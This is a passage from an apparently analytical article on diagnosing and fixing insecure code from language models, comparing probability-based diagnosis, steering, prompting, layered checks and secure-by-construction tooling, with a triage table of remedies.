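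They tested none of these remedies. Their experiments measured the three quantities in base models, and they based their recommendations on those measurements, including the suggestion that a model with a stronger preference for insecure code needs a more forceful security prompt.

*SoK* makes a similar argument based on models' behaviour rather than their probabilities. A model may be unaware of a rule, fail to recognise that it applies, add an incomplete defence, put a check in the wrong place, or block an attack only by breaking the program. *SoK* argues that these cases "demand different remedies". For incomplete defences, it recommends replacing broad principles such as "validate input" with the exact library call or pattern. But it applied each remedy it tested to every task, so it did not test matching remedies to failures either.

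Both versions of the argument depend on the assumptions that a diagnosis can separate the failures, that each remedy acts mainly on the failure assigned to it, and that choosing remedies by diagnosis produces better code than treating every case alike.

### Can probabilities separate the failures?

Fluency and preference are calculated from the same token probabilities and differ only in how they treat length. A secure version that is less fluent but has the higher total probability must therefore contain fewer tokens. This means Melo and colleagues' rule for adding training data applies only when the fix makes the code shorter.

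Suppose the vulnerable version has 30 tokens and a perplexity of 5, for a log-probability of −30 × ln 5 ≈ −48. The secure version is less familiar to the model, with a perplexity of 6:

| Length of secure version | Log-probability | Result | Prescribed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | −36 | Preferred but less fluent | More secure examples |
| 40 tokens | −72 | Neither preferred nor fluent | Retraining against the insecure version |

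The secure code is equally unfamiliar per token in both rows, but doubling its length changes the recommendation. Since most security fixes add code, the rule will rarely recommend more examples, even when the model was trained on too few. It recommends changing the model in about 85% of pairs, so in practice it comes close to recommending the same remedy for every pair.

Melo and colleagues defend the separation by showing that preference and fluency are almost uncorrelated, but differences in length could also produce that result. When they analysed the size of the differences, preference and fluency contributed equally to one main component, which explained 63% of the variation.

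The study's table also appears to contain an error. It describes pairs in which the secure version wins only on confidence as cases where the model is confident in the insecure version, but by the study's definition, the model is more confident in the secure one. The NumPy pair discussed earlier is an example.

Behavioural tests can separate the failures better because they change one thing at a time. If a general reminder to write secure code removes a flaw, the model could already write the defence. If fixing a nearby function removes it, the model was probably copying the flaw from there. Each condition needs several attempts, since a model may write secure code on the second try by chance. Trying an easy remedy, such as the reminder, often both tests for the failure and fixes it.

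### Does each remedy act on its own failure?

The remedies overlap heavily. Both versions of the NumPy code have 187 tokens, so to make the fixed version as fluent as the vulnerable one, training would have to raise its log-probability by 4.91 nats relative to the other, which would also make the two equally probable. Any remedy that equalises fluency between versions of the same length also equalises preference.

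A single remedy can also work on flaws that look very different inside a model. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 pairs of programs. The programs in each pair differ in one cryptographic choice, such as SHA-256 instead of SHA-1 or a random key instead of a fixed one. The pairs cover ten kinds of mistake in four programming languages. For each pair, they subtracted the model's average internal activations for the insecure program from those for the secure one to get a direction for that repair.

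The directions depended much more on the kind of mistake than on the language. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.61 to 0.69 for the same mistake in different languages and 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. Comparing repairs with those in the other three languages correctly identified the kind of mistake in at least 38 of 40 cases for each of five models.

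Lu and colleagues then looked for one direction that all the repairs partly shared. They first gave every repair equal weight, because some repairs changed the activations 14 to 22 times as much as others. Adding the shared direction during generation raised the rate of secure choices by 5.3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. It also helped with kinds of mistake that the researchers had left out when calculating the direction.

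This weakens the case for a separate remedy for each type of flaw. But it does not settle which level should handle which cause, because the ten categories describe flaws in the code rather than why the model produced them.

There is also some evidence that a remedy can work on some kinds of vulnerability and not others. In a master's thesis at York University in Canada, *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) tested POSec, which automatically optimises security prompts and keeps the model's attention on them as it writes. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, POSec fixed 29 of 69 failed tasks, including every cross-site scripting task but none involving improper input validation or weak cryptography.

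Sivapiran proposes that prompts work best when a standard library call solves the problem. This is plausible, but the benchmark has only about four tasks per CWE (119 tasks across 31 CWEs), so the rates for individual weaknesses are very uncertain. A clearer pattern is that, before the treatment, 71% of attempts at the recovered tasks produced working code, compared with 28.5% for the others. This supports fixing broken functionality before trying to improve security.

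### Has choosing by diagnosis beaten a uniform remedy?

The closest experiment, *JevVibe* (Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi, 2026), diagnoses the type of weakness but always applies the same kind of repair. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote code for 1,916 tasks, a classifier chose the most likely weakness from a list of 50, and Qwen rewrote the code using that label and its definition. The paper compares Qwen's own diagnoses with those of Jev, a model built to choose from fixed lists.

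| Source of diagnosis | Correct first choice on the benchmark's sample code | Programs that passed the security detector |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis or repair | – | 63.5% |
| Qwen | 33.5% | 66.1% |
| Jev | 45.8% | 70.7% |

The better classifier led to better repairs, which is evidence that diagnosis matters. But the study did not test Qwen's rewrites without a label, so its results don't separate the effect of diagnosis from that of a second attempt. The classifier had to name a weakness even when the code was secure. Both kinds of repair made some secure programs insecure, and the detector did not check whether the programs worked.

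Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared remedies at two levels, fine-tuning and prompting, but they tried each technique on every scenario instead of choosing one based on the cause of the flaw.

Neither study shows how to choose between secure examples, preference tuning and a scanner. Sivapiran lists choosing the right intervention automatically as future work. The thesis offers some evidence, though, that different levels complement each other. In one study, preference tuning with DPO and a related method improved scores for qualities such as readability and coding style by 10.6% on average. In the other, prompt optimisation helped DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B write at least one secure, working program in ten attempts on 66% of tasks, up from 41%.

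Sivapiran concludes that tuning offers breadth and prompting offers depth, but the tuning study did not score security. The thesis also never combined the two, so their gains might add up, or both might fix the same easy cases. The prompting result depends on someone finding the good program among ten. With two attempts, the gain was only about 7 points.

### The case for layers

The main alternative to matching interventions to causes is layered defence, which applies every practical check whatever the cause. A CI scan that blocks database queries built by joining strings is useful whether the model never learned about placeholders, learned about them but didn't use them, or copied an old query. This approach doesn't require an explanation of the model's behaviour, and it also covers human mistakes.

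*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) supports combining checks. Its pipelines of several models with static analysis and patching beat a single model on both datasets. But how much each added layer helps depends on whether it catches flaws the others miss.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 suggestions are insecure and each of three checks catches half of them. If the checks' misses are independent, 300 × 0.5³, or about 38, insecure suggestions remain. Now suppose half of the 300 are easy to catch and half are hard, and each check catches 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. Each check still catches half of the 300 on its own, but about 109 hard ones get past all three. A team in this position should replace one of the checks with a different kind, such as a test of whether one user can open another's invoice.

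False alarms also accumulate. If each check wrongly flags 5% of secure code and their errors are independent, three checks together flag about 14%. This is a bigger problem when a model acts on the alerts than when a person reads them.

Layering checks is a good default when they are reliable and take little effort to run, but teams still need to diagnose failures. If the same flaw reaches the last check every week, finding its cause may take less work than catching it repeatedly.

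### Preventing flaws by construction

A third approach makes insecure code hard or impossible to write. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that using one fallible model to check another will always leave rare flaws for a determined attacker. A defender must search a huge number of possible program states in limited time, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw. Finding no flaws is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, and a stronger model may find flaws next year that today's model missed.

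Livshits proposes hard rules during generation, such as automatically inserting a bounds check at every array access. Part of the argument is that most security fixes change only one or two lines, so software could enforce them locally. This is less convincing for missing permissions and other flaws that depend on the whole application. Livshits also favours diffusion models, which revise a whole program at once, but does not test such a system.

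Developers can already get some of these guarantees from languages, libraries and databases:

| Flaw | What prevents it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of an array | A language that checks array bounds, such as Java, Go or safe Rust | The program may still crash or stop |
| Cross-site scripting | Page templates that escape text by default | A developer can mark untrusted text as safe |
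| SQL injection | A database library that accepts values only through placeholders | Code may bypass the library |
| Reading another customer's invoice | A database rule that returns only the current customer's rows | Someone must write the rule correctly |

These defences work even when the model's training did not cover the flaw. *SoK* found examples in web applications, where path handling and permission checks built into a framework stopped attacks even though the generated function contained no defence.

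They also make automatic checking easier. Scanners struggle to detect a missing bounds check or ownership condition, but they can easily find Rust's `unsafe` keyword or a template command that turns off escaping. The team can then require a person to approve each exception.

Existing software is the main obstacle to adopting a safer language. Rewriting a large C project costs far more than adding a scanner and may introduce other bugs. New projects and new components are the best places to start.

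Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification, but Livshits doubts that it suits people who accept generated code with little inspection. Astrogator, one system Livshits discusses, verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. Someone still has to judge the cases it cannot settle and confirm that the specification matches what the user wanted.

### Three cases

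The following cases are hypothetical. They show how a developer could move from a symptom to a test and then to a remedy.

#### An unfamiliar new API

A payment library has replaced `parse_event(body)`, which accepts any message, with `verify_event(body, signature)`, which rejects forged ones. The model finished training before the change, so it still writes the old call. An attacker could then send a fake payment confirmation for an order.

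The developer runs the request several times with a general security reminder, then several times with the new documentation. If only the documentation helps, the model probably lacked the knowledge. The first remedy is to retrieve that documentation whenever someone asks for payment code.

RESCUE, Shi and Zhang's retrieval system, could do this because it searches partly by the library calls in a first draft. A model that hasn't learned `verify_event` won't call it in the draft, so the maintainer should file the warning under `parse_event`. If retrieval is unreliable, a lint rule can ban the old call. Retraining makes sense only for someone who controls the weights and expects the new library to remain stable.

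The probability test could lead to the wrong remedy here. The secure call is longer and less familiar, so the remedy in Melo and colleagues' table would probably be contrastive training rather than more examples.

#### A known defence omitted

A model writes a page that lets users download files, but the code joins the folder path and the requested file name without checking the result, so a visitor can use `../` to reach files outside the folder.

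The developer tests whether the model can recognise the flaw by asking it to review this code and, in a separate conversation, a corrected version. The second review shows whether the model criticises everything. If the model flags only the vulnerable version, and writes the check when reminded, it probably has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it.

The first remedy is to name path traversal in the prompt. The developer should still test the finished page, because a model can produce insecure code even when given the right advice. *SecReason* found that retrieved security advice worked better than a general instruction in every comparison, but some of the code was still insecure. It proposes inserting a warning about the specific flaw while the model is writing the code. This used fewer tokens than repairing the code afterwards, although a badly placed warning could break the program.

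If a model's code has the same omission across many projects, a company that controls the weights could try preference tuning the model on its own mistakes, as ProSec does.

#### A flaw copied from the repository

An agent adds a function to a C project and leaves out a length check that an older function nearby also lacks. The developer fixes the older function in a separate copy of the project, deletes the agent's code and runs the task again several times. If the new code includes the check, the agent probably copied the flaw from the older function.

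The first remedy is to fix the insecure function in the existing code and search for others like it. The fallback is a reminder to the agent or a review stage. Sun and colleagues found that the best wording for the reminder varied by agent. For GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, a general security reminder did the most to narrow the gap between results in secure and insecure surrounding code, while a warning about copying bugs worked better for the two GPT models.

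Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could be copied again and steadily weaken a project. In their web-service tests, the effect grew as they increased the number of neighbouring services from one to five. But they studied only one round of coding, and a rough calculation suggests the cycle has a limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of C and C++ attempts in secure surroundings and 58% in insecure ones. Suppose each new function copies one existing function at random, and a share x of those functions is insecure. The insecure share of new code is then

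0.09 × (1 − x) + 0.58 × x

This equals x when x is about 18%, so a clean project would slowly get worse and a very insecure one would slowly improve. With a security reminder, the failure rates were 0% and 32%, and the insecure share would fall towards zero. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents don't copy at random and the experiment used tasks where copying was easy. But they suggest that a reminder could matter more over many changes than in any single one.

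### A triage table

The same approach works for other failures. A team should start at the top of this table, since it learns little from testing the security of broken code.

| Failure | Evidence | First remedy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken function | The code fails its functional tests | Let the agent run the code and correct it | A smaller task or a stronger model |
| Missing knowledge | Documentation helps but a reminder does not | Retrieve the documentation or a secure example | Ban the old call, or add training examples |
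| Known defence omitted | A reminder makes the model add the defence | Name the likely weakness in the prompt | Review the finished code, or use preference tuning |
| Defence with a wrong detail | The code has a check but the exploit succeeds | Supply the exact secure call and the failed test | Use a library that handles the detail itself |
| Copied flaw | The flaw disappears when the nearby code is fixed | Fix the original and its copies | Add a warning and a review stage |
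| Unstated policy | The code becomes secure when the request states the rule | Put the rule in the specification and test it | Enforce the rule in the database or framework |

The order of the remedies reflects effort and risk as well as evidence. A prompt takes minutes to change and is easy to undo, while retraining may affect every other task the model performs. A serious flaw needs an immediate block, and its cause can be diagnosed afterwards.

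### Who can act

Even the best remedy in theory does not help people who cannot apply it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) notes, for instance, that SVEN's learned prefixes need access to the model, which people who prompt a hosted agent do not have. Sun and colleagues therefore give separate advice to three groups.

Model makers should train models on many coding tasks in which the existing code is vulnerable, so that the models learn when to depart from a project's conventions. This directly targets the copying of insecure code, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

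Harness developers should tell agents by default to question existing code and follow secure practice, and should consider adding a review after the code is written. Their choices matter most for users who cannot diagnose a flaw themselves. They should also be careful with instructions to match a project's style, which increased copying in Sun's experiments.

Software developers should include a security reminder in their requests and fix known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work. They also have to supply the rules of their own application that no general model or scanner can infer.

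The division changes as agents become more independent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person approves every suggestion before it enters the file. At the fifth, the person sees only the finished result, such as a proposed change or a deployed application, and at the sixth, only the agent's general policies and any exceptions. A remedy that depends on a developer noticing a warning beside a line of code stops working long before the highest levels, so automatic tests and enforced limits have to replace it.

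Organisations and governments have a role too. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun et al., 2024), a CSET report, recommends applying existing secure-development practices to all code, whoever or whatever wrote it, and suggests extending secure-by-design principles to code models. Small organisations with few security staff will find this harder than larger ones, so safe defaults in widely used models, harnesses and libraries are especially valuable.
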